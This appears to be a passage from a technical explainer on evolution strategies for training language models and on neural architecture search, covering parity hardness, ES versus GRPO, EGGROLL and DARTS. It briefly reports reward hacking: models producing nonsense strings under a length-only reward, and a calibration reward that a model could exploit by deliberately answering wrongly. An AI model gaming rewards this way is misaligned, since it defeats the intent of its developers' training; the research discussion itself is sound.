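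Gradients give little help in finding the hidden subset of a parity problem because a nearly correct guess does no better than chance. If the hidden subset is positions 1, 2 and 3, a network that computes the parity of positions 1 and 2 is right on exactly half of the inputs. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so the 2ᵈ parities of d bits are all uncorrelated with each other. With squared error, the loss depends on the hidden subset only through the correlation between the network's output and the correct answer. For outputs of about size 1, the squares of the correlations with all 2ᵈ parities add up to at most about 1. At d = 30 the typical correlation is therefore at most about 1 in 33,000, and detecting it takes around a billion examples, whereas algebra finds the subset from slightly more than 30.

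Smoothing helps when a landscape has a broad slope beneath its ripples or jumps, but here there is none. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that, at every setting of the weights, the gradient is nearly the same whichever subset is correct, so averaging it over nearby settings doesn't help. Evolution strategies also fail, because the differences in score between perturbed copies carry almost no information about the correct subset.

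Those proofs concern a subset chosen at random, so they do not explain why networks also struggle with one particular parity, such as that of all d positions. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) partly fill this gap in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* by proving that a noisy version of gradient descent on networks with one hidden layer fails for any fixed parity above a minimal size. Ordinary networks can learn parities of small subsets efficiently, even when d is large.

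The starting weights also matter. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient descent can learn the parity of all positions if every initial weight is randomly either +1 or −1. Adding enough Gaussian noise to those weights makes it fail. A developer with an unfamiliar objective would not know which starting weights to choose.

A more general remedy is to reward intermediate steps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network k small images, each of a line sloping up or down, and trained it to output the parity of the slopes. When they trained only on the final answer, learning slowed sharply as k grew, until the network made no progress even with 20,000 training steps. When they also trained the part that reads each image on the direction of its line, the network did much better with only 2,500 steps. A similar difficulty arises when training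 reasoning models on problems they never solve. In Bay and Yearick's data, 4 per cent of problems had no correct answer in 64 attempts. GRPO gets no gradient from these problems, so the developer has to supply easier versions or give credit for partial progress.

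## Using evolution strategies to train large models

Evolution strategies (ES) can also train a language model when its answers are simply marked right or wrong. Unlike GRPO, ES needs no backward pass, only the scores of randomly perturbed copies of the model. Until 2025 most researchers thought this could not work with billions of parameters because the gradient estimate would be too noisy. With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the random part of each update is about 15,000 times as long as the part that follows the gradient.

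### From game-playing networks to language models

ES had already worked on small networks. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train networks that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots, with results comparable to the reinforcement learning of the time. Sarkar and colleagues give the OpenAI team's largest population as 1,440 copies, while Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) give it as 10,000 in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. Later work reached a few million parameters. A theoretical analysis from 2019 then suggested that the difficulty of searching over weights grows with the square of the number of parameters, while the difficulty for methods that randomise actions grows with the fourth power of the length of the task.

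Qiu and colleagues applied ES to every weight of seven open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each update used only 30 perturbed copies of the model, with a noise scale of σ = 0.001. The copies always chose their most probable next token, so any difference in score came from the weights. The method converted the 30 scores to z-scores (distances from their average, in standard deviations) and used these to weight the perturbations. Each process perturbed its model in place, one layer at a time, and stored only the random seed for the noise, so it needed little more memory than running the model.

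The main task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine a few given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 makes 950. The table shows the percentage of 2,000 test questions that each model solved.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO, 30 answers per question | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
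| Qwen-2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

All methods evaluated the same number of answers, and ES used the same settings throughout. Qiu and colleagues tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model, but over only four combinations of learning rate and penalty. The difference was clearest for the smallest model. GRPO gets no gradient from a question when all the sampled answers are wrong, whereas some perturbed copies of a weak model may solve a few questions by chance.

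Qiu and colleagues also claim that ES copes better with long tasks because it does not add noise at every token. Their point about noise is sound, but their experiments did not vary task length, and they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for their explanation of why ES did better.

The evidence on reward hacking (scoring well in a way the designer did not intend) is weaker. Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers, with a reward that depended only on length. GRPO with little or no penalty for drifting from the original model sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols, and ES never did. They explain this by saying that ES maximises the average score of many randomly altered copies of the model, so a trick has to keep working when the weights change. But the experiment used only two training prompts and eight test prompts, and ES could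 still favour a trick that works despite such changes, so the result gives little assurance about other rewards.

### Why 30 copies can be enough

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes several researchers from the original study, examines why such a noisy update works. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles for 500 steps. Early in training, many of the 30 perturbed copies beat the unperturbed model. Later almost none did, but the model kept improving. The same thing happened on Countdown and in a 60,000-parameter network that learned to recognise handwritten digits.

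The update does less harm than the perturbations because it is much shorter. Each perturbation moves the weights about σ√n, which is 84 for 7 billion parameters. Averaging 30 of them, with the researchers' step size of α = 0.0005, gives an update only about 7.6 long. On a curved landscape, the performance lost by moving sideways grows with the square of the distance, so the update loses about 120 times less than a typical perturbed copy does.

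Suppose the copies score 12 points below the unperturbed model on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the gradient accounts for 1 point of that spread. Almost every copy is worse than the original, but the update still improves the model by 0.15 points, because moving along the gradient adds 0.25 points and curvature subtracts only 12/120 = 0.1 points. The copies' average drop does not affect the update, because converting scores to z-scores subtracts the average.

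Dailey and colleagues derive the expected gain per step as

α·g²/√(g² + σ²·q/2 + s²/σ²) − α²·c/(2N)

where g is the length of the gradient, N the number of copies and s the size of fine ripples in the score. The landscape's curvature enters through c, the sum of the curvatures over all directions, and q, the sum of their squares. The number of copies appears only in the last term. Once N is large enough to make that term small, more copies hardly help, and in the sudoku run the gain levelled off at about 30. This is possible because the score barely changes in most directions, so moving 15,000 units sideways for each unit forward does little harm.

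Dailey and colleagues also tried moving the model toward only the best of the 30 copies, with the step scaled down to the length of a normal update. The model improved, but clearly less than with the weighted average.

### Whether small noise leaves any smoothing

Sarkar and colleagues proved that the ES update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of parameters n grows, provided σ shrinks faster than 1/√n. A landscape made of quadratic bowls and cubic terms illustrates why. Smoothing a bowl shifts the whole surface by the same amount and leaves its slopes unchanged. Smoothing cubic terms does change the slopes, by an amount that can grow like σ²n because each parameter may contribute. This change disappears if σ is far below 1/√n and stays a fixed size if σ is about 1/√n. If σ is much larger, the update can grow without limit as models get bigger.

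When σ is far below 1/√n, ES has no smoothing benefit, and the only reasons to use it are that it needs less memory than backpropagation and works with software or hardware that has no backward pass.

The successful runs on language models do not seem to be in that regime. For 7 billion parameters, 1/√n is about 0.000012, and σ = 0.001 is about 84 times larger. This comparison is rough because the theorem gives the rate at which σ must shrink, not a particular value. A stronger reason is that the theorem assumes the objective is smooth in a region of fixed size around the current weights. When a model always picks its most probable token, a small enough change to the weights leaves every answer the same, so the number of correct answers is constant nearby and its gradient is zero. An ES update with vanishing σ would then have no signal to follow.

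The experiments agree. Dailey and colleagues plotted sudoku accuracy along a random direction and found ripples much finer than the perturbations. They then trained with σ = 0.0001 and 0.00025. More copies beat the unperturbed model, but training made much less progress than at 0.001, because the ripples drowned out the differences between good and bad directions. In their formula the best width is

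σ = (2s²/q)^(1/4)

so halving the ripples, for example by scoring each copy on more questions, lowers the best σ by about 30 per cent. For right-or-wrong rewards, then, the smoothing is doing real work, and choosing σ so that some copies beat the original is a mistake.

### Low-rank perturbations and very large populations

Thirty copies may be enough to tune a trained model, but other uses need many more, and running them is slow on GPUs. A GPU works fastest when it loads one weight matrix and applies it to many inputs, but ordinary ES gives every copy its own matrix. Sarkar and colleagues calculate that an H100 has to do about 300 operations for each byte it reads from memory to be fully used, while ES with a different perturbation for each input does less than one.

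Their method, EGGROLL, makes each perturbation the product of two thin matrices. In the simplest case, rank 1, it is the product of a column A and a row B. For an input u and a weight matrix M, the perturbed layer computes

u·Mᵀ + σ·(u·B)·Aᵀ

All the copies share M, so the GPU can compute the first term for every copy in one large multiplication. The second term is a single number, u·B, multiplied by a short list. If u = (1, 2), B = (1, −1), A = (2, 1) and σ = 0.1, then u·B = −1 and the perturbation adds (−0.2, −0.1) to the output. The full 2 × 2 perturbation matrix would give the same result, but the GPU never has to build it. For an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, the two lists hold 16,384 numbers instead of 67 million, and the perturbation adds about 0.03 per cent to the arithmetic.

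The weighted sum of many such perturbations is a full matrix, so the update can still change the weights in any direction. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the update converges to that of ordinary ES as the rank rises or, under further conditions, as the model grows. In 16 reinforcement-learning environments, rank-limited ES did better than ordinary ES in seven, about as well in seven and worse in two.

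They report that EGGROLL is over a hundred times faster than ordinary ES and reaches up to 91 per cent of the speed of running the model alone. These figures come from a single 8,192-wide layer on one GPU, with the random numbers generated in advance and a different perturbation for every input. The bottleneck disappears if each perturbation serves at least 324 inputs at once, and Dailey and colleagues scored each copy on 800 puzzles. EGGROLL therefore helps most when users need thousands of different perturbations. In complete training runs on small multi-agent tasks, it was up to 2.4 times faster.

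### A language model with integer weights

The largest population, 1,048,576 copies, trained a language model that backpropagation could not train directly. The model's weights are 8-bit integers from −127 to 127, and all its calculations use integers. It is a recurrent network with about 4.9 million weights in six layers, each 256 units wide. It has no activation functions, because clipping results to the 8-bit range already makes it nonlinear. For each pair of opposite perturbations, the training method uses only which one scored better. A weight moves up or down by one when the combined results of these comparisons pass a threshold.

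The integer model's test loss was 3.40 bits per byte, 5 per cent lower than the 3.58 of a transformer of the same depth and width that Sarkar and colleagues trained by backpropagation in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. But the baseline was weak. It was trained on only 16 sequences per step, using plain gradient descent instead of Adam or a similar optimizer, which developers normally use for transformers. Both losses are also poor in absolute terms, since the file compressor gzip needs only about 3 bits per byte on Wikipedia text.

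The ES run used around 180 times as many GPU-hours as the baseline. Sarkar and colleagues present this as a way to use extra computing to improve results when data are limited, but they did not give the baseline the same amount of computing for a better optimizer, a larger network or more passes over the data. Their tests also suggest that a population of a million needs about 256 sequences per step to reach its best loss, so some of the copies in the run with 16 probably did not help.

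The experiment shows that ES can train an integer network from scratch without training becoming unstable. Population size was critical, and a run with two copies did far worse on the same data. Integer hardware is simpler and uses less energy, so such models could eventually become attractive, but a 5-million-weight model is a long way from that point.

Sarkar and colleagues also used ES to repair a trained model. They rounded the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model to 8-bit integers, after which it could not solve any problem in GSM8K. They then used ES to train the integer weights to match the original model's predictions, and the model could again solve some of the problems. They did not compare ES with the straight-through method, the usual way to train rounded weights.

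### Comparisons with GRPO

Several groups have now compared ES with GRPO or similar reinforcement learning. The margins differ a great deal.

| Work | Model and test | Reinforcement learning | ES | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5, 7 billion, Countdown | 52.8% | 66.8% | Same number of answers |
| Sarkar and colleagues | RWKV-7, 1.5 billion, Countdown | 23% | 35% | One GPU, same time |
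| Sarkar and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion, five mathematics tests | 41.4% | 41.4% | Similar settings; reinforcement-learning scores from another paper |

The second row favours ES. RWKV-7 is a recurrent model, which needs less memory per answer than a transformer, so ES could run more than a thousand answers in parallel on the GPU. GRPO had room for only 64, far below the 1,024 answers per update at which Wei and colleagues found GRPO matching or beating PPO on mathematics. The comparison is fair for someone with a single GPU, but it is weak evidence of how GRPO would perform with enough memory. A larger test on GSM8K, with eight GPUs, had a similar imbalance, with 8,192 answers for ES and 256 for GRPO.

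In the third row, ES and reinforcement learning have the same average but differ on individual benchmarks. ES scored 75.8 per cent on MATH500 against 67.4 for reinforcement learning, which scored 40.1 per cent on MinervaMath against 31.3 for ES. These gaps of more than 8 points in opposite directions suggest that the two methods trained noticeably different models, or that the setups differed in ways that don't show in the averages.

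Sarkar and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 12 hours on 32 GPUs, a setup in which GRPO did not fit in memory. The model's score on the 2025 AIME competition rose from 7 to 33 per cent, or from 2 correct answers to 10 out of 30. Its score on the 2024 competition rose from 13 to 30 per cent, but they had used that competition to choose the best version of the model.

*DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from an independent group at Xi'an Jiaotong University, reports average GSM8K accuracy over five models of 72.07 per cent for plain ES and 73.26 per cent for GRPO. The group's own version of ES, which weights questions by difficulty and replays selected ones, reached 73.53 per cent. The paper also reports that this version took less time and GPU memory than GRPO, even when GRPO trained only a small low-rank addition to the model's weights. These results show that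 ES works outside the laboratory that revived it, but its wide lead on Countdown did not carry over to GSM8K.

Researchers also disagree about the side effects of ES. In the short-answer experiment, Qiu and colleagues found that ES changed the model's behaviour less than GRPO did for a similar reward. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that ES makes models lose earlier abilities. Large sideways movements of the weights are a plausible cause, since a movement that is harmless for sudoku may affect translation. Anyone who uses ES on a general-purpose model should therefore test the model on unrelated tasks during training.

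### Rewards that join separate answers

ES needs only one score per copy of the model, and that score can combine any number of outputs. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, used this to train models to recognise which questions they can answer. Each copy answers a factual question and, in a separate conversation, states whether it knows the answer. The reward is 1 point for a correct answer plus 1 point if the claim about knowing matches whether the answer was correct.

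If only the match were rewarded, the model could exploit the reward by deliberately answering wrongly and always claiming ignorance. Park and colleagues had to add the point for correctness to prevent this, which is another reason to doubt that ES alone protects against reward hacking.

The result was measured with a score called d′, which compares how often the model claims to know the answer on questions it gets right and on questions it gets wrong. If the rates are 70 and 35 per cent, d′ is 0.91, and equal rates give 0. Across five open models, training raised d′ from a range of 0.04–0.64 to 0.89–1.02. GPT 5.2 scored 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95, though both answered far more questions correctly than the open models. Most of the improvement came from a small share of the weight changes, which fits the idea that only a few directions matter.

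Gradient methods can handle a reward that depends jointly on two answers from separate conversations, although Park and colleagues argue otherwise. They are right that backpropagation through the reward cannot pass between the conversations, but a score-function estimate does not need it to. It can multiply the joint reward by the sum of the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. ES is more convenient here, since the same code works for any reward.

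The same applies to pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. Sarkar and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on this objective with k = 4, and its answers became more varied. When they trained it on single-answer accuracy, it converged towards one answer per question. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) studies pass@k on mathematics, comparing ES-trained models with published ones trained by reinforcement learning. GRPO could use a pass@k reward by giving each group of four answers a shared score, but it would then have a quarter as many scores to learn from.

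Sarkar and colleagues also trained a 360-million-parameter model of stock-market orders to sell 30 shares, with simulated profit as the reward. Average profit rose from about 4,700 to 12,000. The training used one fixed period for one company's shares, so the gain does not show that the model would make money at other times.

### When ES is worth its evaluations

ES is a poor choice when the loss is differentiable and the backward pass fits in memory. In supervised training on given text, backpropagation computes the full gradient with about as much compute as three forward runs. ES with 30 perturbed copies of the model takes 30 forward runs and produces an update that is mostly noise.

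With right-or-wrong rewards, ES and GRPO are closer, because GRPO's gradient is noisy too and both methods have to generate answers. If generating an answer takes one unit of time and GRPO's forward and backward passes take another half, ES can use 1.5 times as many answers for the same amount of computing. ES also saves memory, since Adam's running averages alone take 112 gigabytes for a 14-billion-parameter model when stored as 32-bit numbers.

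The number of answers can still be large. The sudoku runs used 30 copies, 800 puzzles and 500 steps, or 12 million answers. DeepSeek-R1 used 5.3 million, though its answers were probably much longer. Dailey and colleagues scored every copy on the full training set to make the effect they were studying visible, so a practical run may need fewer answers.

A fairly easy way to test whether a task suits ES is to score the same 30 copies on two separate halves of the questions and compare the rankings. If the rankings are unrelated, the differences between copies are noise, and the remedy is more questions per copy or a larger σ. If they agree, ES has a signal to follow, and a short run will show whether 30 copies are enough.

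ES is best suited to trained models that need a modest change and whose scores can be computed in parallel with little compute. It is also worth trying when the model contains parts that block backpropagation, or when the backward pass does not fit on the available hardware. In theory, ES should suit tasks in which an agent acts for hours, but comparisons with GRPO have so far used mathematics and number puzzles. Training from scratch is the weakest case, given the 180-fold difference in GPU-hours. A claim that ES beats reinforcement learning is most convincing when both methods used the same number of GPU-hours and the GRPO baseline had at least several hundred answers per update.

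## Choosing an architecture by search

Evolution strategies adjust a network's weights but not its design. Choosing the design is a discrete problem, and scoring one candidate normally means training it. Neural architecture search automates this choice using a search space (the set of allowed designs), a rule for proposing designs and a way to score them.

A design is a graph. Its nodes hold data, such as the features of an image, and each connection applies an operation, such as a convolution, a pooling step (which summarises neighbouring values) or a skip connection (which passes its input on unchanged). Most searches design only a small block, called a cell, and stack copies of it. In *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018), a cell has four intermediate nodes, and each takes two inputs from earlier nodes and applies one of seven operations to each input. The four nodes have 1, 3, 6 and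 10 possible pairs of inputs, which multiply to 180 wirings. There are 49⁴ ways to assign the operations, which gives about a billion cells. The search designs two kinds of cell, so even this restricted space contains about 10¹⁸ networks.

### Proposing one design at a time

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained a small recurrent network, the controller, to generate network designs one choice at a time, such as the height, width and number of a layer's filters. They trained each proposed network for 50 passes through the data and used the cube of its accuracy on held-out images as the reward. Because accuracy has no useful gradient, they updated the controller with the score-function estimate, using a running average of past accuracies as the baseline. GRPO later applied the same idea to language models' answers.

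The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time. The best had an error rate of 3.65 per cent on CIFAR-10, 0.09 percentage points lower than the best hand-designed network of a similar type. However, another hand-designed network had already reached 3.46 per cent. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey, reports that the search used 800 GPUs for two weeks, or about 11,200 GPU-days.

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, needed no controller:

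1. Train 100 random designs as the starting population.
2. Draw 25 of them at random and take the most accurate as the parent.
3. Copy the parent and make one random change, either swapping an operation or reconnecting an input.
4. Train the new design, add it to the population and remove the oldest one. Return to step 2.

Removing the oldest design instead of the worst stops the search from settling on designs that did well early. A design that scored well by luck eventually drops out, and its line continues only if its descendants also score well after their own training.

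Real and colleagues ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, with the same training code. Each run trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs in about seven days. Evolution found accurate networks sooner than reinforcement learning, which reached a similar accuracy by the end, and both beat random search. At full size, the evolved networks needed fewer arithmetic operations than those from reinforcement learning.

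### Mixing all the options

DARTS avoids training thousands of networks by using a relaxation. It puts every candidate operation on every connection and mixes their outputs. Operation o gets the share

exp(α_o) / Σ exp(α_o′), summed over all the candidates o′

where the α values are adjustable numbers. If α is 1 for a convolution and 0 for a skip connection and a pooling step, the shares are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Unlike Gumbel-softmax, the mixture contains no random noise. After the search, DARTS keeps the operations with the largest shares, discards the rest and trains the resulting network from scratch.

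Finding the shares means solving two problems, one nested inside the other:

- outer problem: choose α to minimise L_val(w*(α), α)
- inner problem: w*(α) is the set of weights w that minimises L_train(w, α)

L_train is the loss on the training data and L_val the loss on held-out data. Solving the inner problem fully for every change in α would mean a training run per update, so DARTS alternates between two small steps:

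1. Compute trial weights w′ = w − ξ·∇_w L_train(w, α), where ξ is a step size, and move α against the gradient of L_val(w′, α).
2. Discard the trial weights and move the real weights w against ∇_w L_train(w, α).

By the chain rule, the gradient in step 1 is

∇_α L_val(w′, α) − ξ · ∇²_{α,w} L_train(w, α) · ∇_{w′} L_val(w′, α)

The middle factor is a huge matrix of second derivatives, but the formula needs only its product with one vector. DARTS estimates this product by moving w slightly forwards and backwards along that vector and comparing the gradients of L_train with respect to α at the two points.

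Liu and colleagues use a small example with L_train = (w − α)² and L_val = αw − 2α + 1. Full training gives w = α, so the held-out loss is (α − 1)² and the best α is 1. Setting the trial step size ξ to 0 saves computing but ignores the effect of α on the weights. The gradient is then w − 2, and the search settles at α = 2, where the loss is 1 instead of 0. With a trial step, it settles at 2/(1 + 2ξ), which is 1.67 for ξ = 0.1. It reaches the correct answer at ξ = 0.5, because one step of that size solves this inner problem. A real network can't be trained in one step, so DARTS has the same kind of bias as other methods that differentiate through a short piece of training.

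| Method | Networks scored | GPU-days | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le, reinforcement learning | 12,800 | About 11,200 (own calculation) | 3.65% |
| Real and colleagues, evolution | 20,000 | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| DARTS, ξ = 0 | One mixed network, four runs | 1.5 | 3.00% |
| DARTS with trial step | One mixed network, four runs | 4 | 2.76% |
| Random baseline of Liu and colleagues | 24 | 4 | 3.29% |

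The errors are only roughly comparable, because Zoph and Le searched a different space and trained their final network without some later techniques. The DARTS figures leave out a day to choose the best of the four runs and 1.5 days to train the final network. Even so, the reduction in computation is close to a thousandfold. When Liu and colleagues tuned α on the same data as the weights, instead of on held-out data, the error rose to between 3.56 and 4.16 per cent, worse than the random baseline.

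### Collapse onto skip connections

Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, ran DARTS on simplified versions of its search space. When each connection offered only a convolution or a skip connection, DARTS chose skip connections almost everywhere. When the options were a convolution and an operation that replaces its input with random noise, it chose noise for five of eight operations. The mixed network's held-out error improved throughout, so it did not reveal these poor choices. In a space of only 81 designs, all of which Zela and colleagues had trained, DARTS came close to the best design and then moved to worse ones after about 40 passes through the data.

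Skip connections have an unfair advantage because they make the mixed network easier to train, as residual connections do in any deep network. In 2021 Ruochen Wang and colleagues explained how this inflates the skip connections' share of the mixture. If a layer's input is already a fair estimate of the features the network needs, and a convolution produces another estimate whose errors are independent of the input's, the best mixture weights each estimate by the inverse of its error variance. With a variance of 1 for the unchanged input and 2 for the convolution, the skip connection gets two-thirds of the weight. But the input is a good estimate only because convolutions in earlier layers refined it, and if every connection keeps only its skip, no operation is left to do so.

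The problem gets worse in deeper search networks. *DARTS without a Validation Set* (2021) reports that a 20-cell search network chose skip connections for as many as all 16 operations. In *DARTS-*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2020) add a separate skip connection alongside the mixture, where it does not compete with the candidate operations. This extra connection stabilises training, so the candidate skip connection no longer gains a larger share of the mixture for doing so.

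Sharp curvature often accompanies the collapse. Zela and colleagues computed the largest eigenvalue of the table of second derivatives of L_val with respect to α, and found that it rose during the search as the chosen designs got worse. Across 24 designs from one space, this eigenvalue had a correlation of 0.867 with the final test error. One likely reason is that DARTS ends by replacing each mixture with a single operation. If this moves α a distance d along a direction of curvature h, the loss rises by about h·d²/2, in proportion to the curvature.

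Zela and colleagues turned this into a stopping rule. If the eigenvalue, averaged over nearby passes through the data, has risen by more than a third in five passes, the search stops and returns the design from five passes earlier. On CIFAR-10, this cut the error from 6.95 to 4.17 per cent in the space with the noise operation and from 4.42 to 3.41 per cent in the space with only convolutions and skips. Curvature is a less reliable guide elsewhere. *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search* (2020) repeated DARTS with seven random seeds and found no obvious collapse, and the curvature rule seemed to reject good designs. Chu and colleagues also warn that the result depends on the threshold.

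### Shared weights misjudge designs

All the designs inside a DARTS network share one set of weights. Other low-compute methods share weights too, including ENAS, which uses a controller trained by reinforcement learning, and NAO, which learns to predict accuracy from a description of the design. Sharing cuts the compute from thousands of GPU-days to about one, but it helps only if designs rank in roughly the same order with shared weights as they would after separate training.

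Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, tested whether shared weights rank architectures correctly, using spaces where they knew the true scores. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. In a space of 32 recurrent networks, each trained separately ten times, tau averaged −0.004. In a space of 423,624 image classifiers it was 0.195, so shared weights put about 60 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

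They then replaced the shared-weight scores with accuracies from a published table of separately trained networks. The chance that ENAS would beat random search with the same budget rose from 7 to 90 per cent, and for NAO from 62 to 92 per cent. Both methods could therefore search well when the scores were accurate. Short training runs can also be misleading. When Li and Talwalkar (2019) trained four designs found by DARTS, the one with the lowest error after 100 passes through the data had the highest after 600.

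### Random search as a control

Yu and colleagues also compared each method's chosen design with one picked at random from the same space, over ten seeds. They did this on CIFAR-10 and on Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, where they measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better.

| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS | 59.88 | 96.79% |
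| DARTS | 60.61 | 96.62% |
| NAO | 61.99 | 96.86% |
| Random pick | 60.13 | 96.44% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that none of the methods significantly outperforms random sampling. That is fair for the recurrent networks but slightly too strong for CIFAR-10, where they found statistically significant gains of less than half a percentage point for ENAS and NAO.

Li and Talwalkar, in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested two versions of random search with about the same compute as DARTS. One version trained many random designs briefly, then repeatedly kept the best quarter and gave them four times as much training. It tried more than 700 designs on CIFAR-10 and reached an average error of 3.03 per cent. The other version trained shared weights on random designs, used those weights to score thousands more, and trained the best from scratch.

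| Method | CIFAR-10 error | Penn Treebank perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, as published | 2.76% | 55.7 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 55.9 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85% | 55.5 |

Random search with other seeds gave a perplexity of 56.5 and, over six runs, an average CIFAR-10 error of 2.92 per cent. The differences between methods are therefore about as large as those between reruns. Li and Talwalkar tuned their method's settings, but the DARTS developers also chose settings for theirs. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers from leading conferences and could not have reproduced any exactly, because each lacked code, random seeds or a record of the tuning.

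Random search does well because people built these spaces from components that already worked, such as separable convolutions and skip connections, and fixed how the cells fit together. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) makes the same point. Much of the quality that papers credited to search therefore came from the space. Search can still help. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) found evolution a more reliable baseline than search guided by shared weights, and *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) reports substantial gains over random search on some large, realistic tasks. Its random control was demanding because every random network's latency had to be within a millisecond of the target.

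### Tuning and transferring the settings

The learning rate, regularisation and similar settings are usually easier to search than architectures, because there are few of them and most are continuous. Population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, searches them during training. In a population of 20 models, each starts with different settings. At intervals, the worst four copy the weights and settings of the best four, multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, and continue training. This takes the compute of 20 training runs but finishes in about the time of one, and it produces a schedule for the settings rather than fixed values. Like meta-gradients, it can find a learning-rate schedule, but it needs only the models' scores. However, it compares unfinished runs, so it has the same short-horizon bias as a learned optimizer trained on short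 runs.

For the largest models even 20 runs are too many, so developers tune a small model and carry its settings over. Without a correction, the best learning rate changes with the model's size. With Adam, each weight moves by about the learning rate η at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. A unit with n inputs adds up n such changes, which tend to push its output in the same direction, so the output changes by about η·n. Doubling the width therefore doubles the effect of a step. Developers can correct for this by making η proportional to 1/n in the hidden layers. If 0.001 is best at a width of 256, they would use 0.0000625 at a width of 4,096.

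Maximal update parametrisation (μP), developed by Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues, combines this rule with matching ones for the initial weights and the output layer. In 2022 they tuned a model of 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one of 6.7 billion, which beat the published GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model once. The theory covers width, and the evidence that settings transfer across depth and training length is mostly experimental. Regularisation settings generally don't transfer, because the right amount depends on the model's size and the data. Meta reported a similar method for its Llama 4 models in 2025.

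### Search in current practice

People designed most of the main architectural changes in leading open-weight models up to 2025. DeepSeek's researchers, for example, designed multi-head latent attention, which compresses what the model stores about earlier tokens, and tested it against alternatives. Automated search did find one widely used component, the activation function x/(1 + e^(−x)) in Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, but it was a rediscovery. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed the function in 2016, and Google researchers found it again by search in 2017 and named it Swish. In 2020 Noam Shazeer combined it by hand with the gating that these models use.

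Automated search has had a clearer role in fitting models to hardware. For its Llama-Nemotron models of 2025, Nvidia started from Meta's Llama models and, for each block, trained many smaller alternatives to imitate its output. It scored each alternative inside the original model, and a solver chose the best combination within limits on speed and memory. One result was a 49-billion-parameter model derived from one with 70 billion. Because every alternative starts from a trained model, scoring one takes far less compute than training a network from scratch. Liquid AI, a US company, also used search to design its LFM2 models of 2025 for phones and other small devices.

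Language-model agents can now propose architectures as well as choose among them. ASI-Arch, a system published by researchers in China in 2025, ran 1,773 experiments in 20,000 GPU-hours and reportedly found 106 new state-of-the-art designs for linear attention, a form of attention whose computation grows only in proportion to text length. The experiments averaged 11 GPU-hours each, enough only for small models, and the designs that performed best may not do so in large models.

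*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) includes a control in its method. A language model first proposes complete designs, of which at most 160 are trained. The best design is made into a template with slots, and a conventional search then tries up to 160 ways of filling them. The maximum of 320 candidates is one-fortieth of the number Zoph and Le trained, and each trains on a single consumer GPU. The test problems include predicting the results of chess games and identifying authors from their text, for which people have not spent years refining a search space.

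The paper reports the seed separately from the best result of the later search, and the seed cannot count as a result of that search. Otherwise, if the search found nothing better, the paper would report the seed again as the search's best result, and the search would appear to have contributed to the score.

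## Searching over programs and prompts

Architecture search chooses among parts that people wrote in advance. A search over programs can produce anything that code can express, such as a new optimiser, but code has no useful slope. The line `w = w - 0.1 * g` performs one step of gradient descent and has 15 characters. Replacing one of them with another printable character gives 1,410 different lines. Most do not run, and some run but do the wrong thing, such as `w = w + 0.1 * g`, which pushes the loss up. The change from a minus sign to a plus sign is discrete, so backpropagation has nothing to differentiate. A numerical optimiser can tune the constant 0.1, because changing it to 0.11 changes the result only slightly. The rest of the line is structure, which has to be found by search.

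### Descending on a relaxed program

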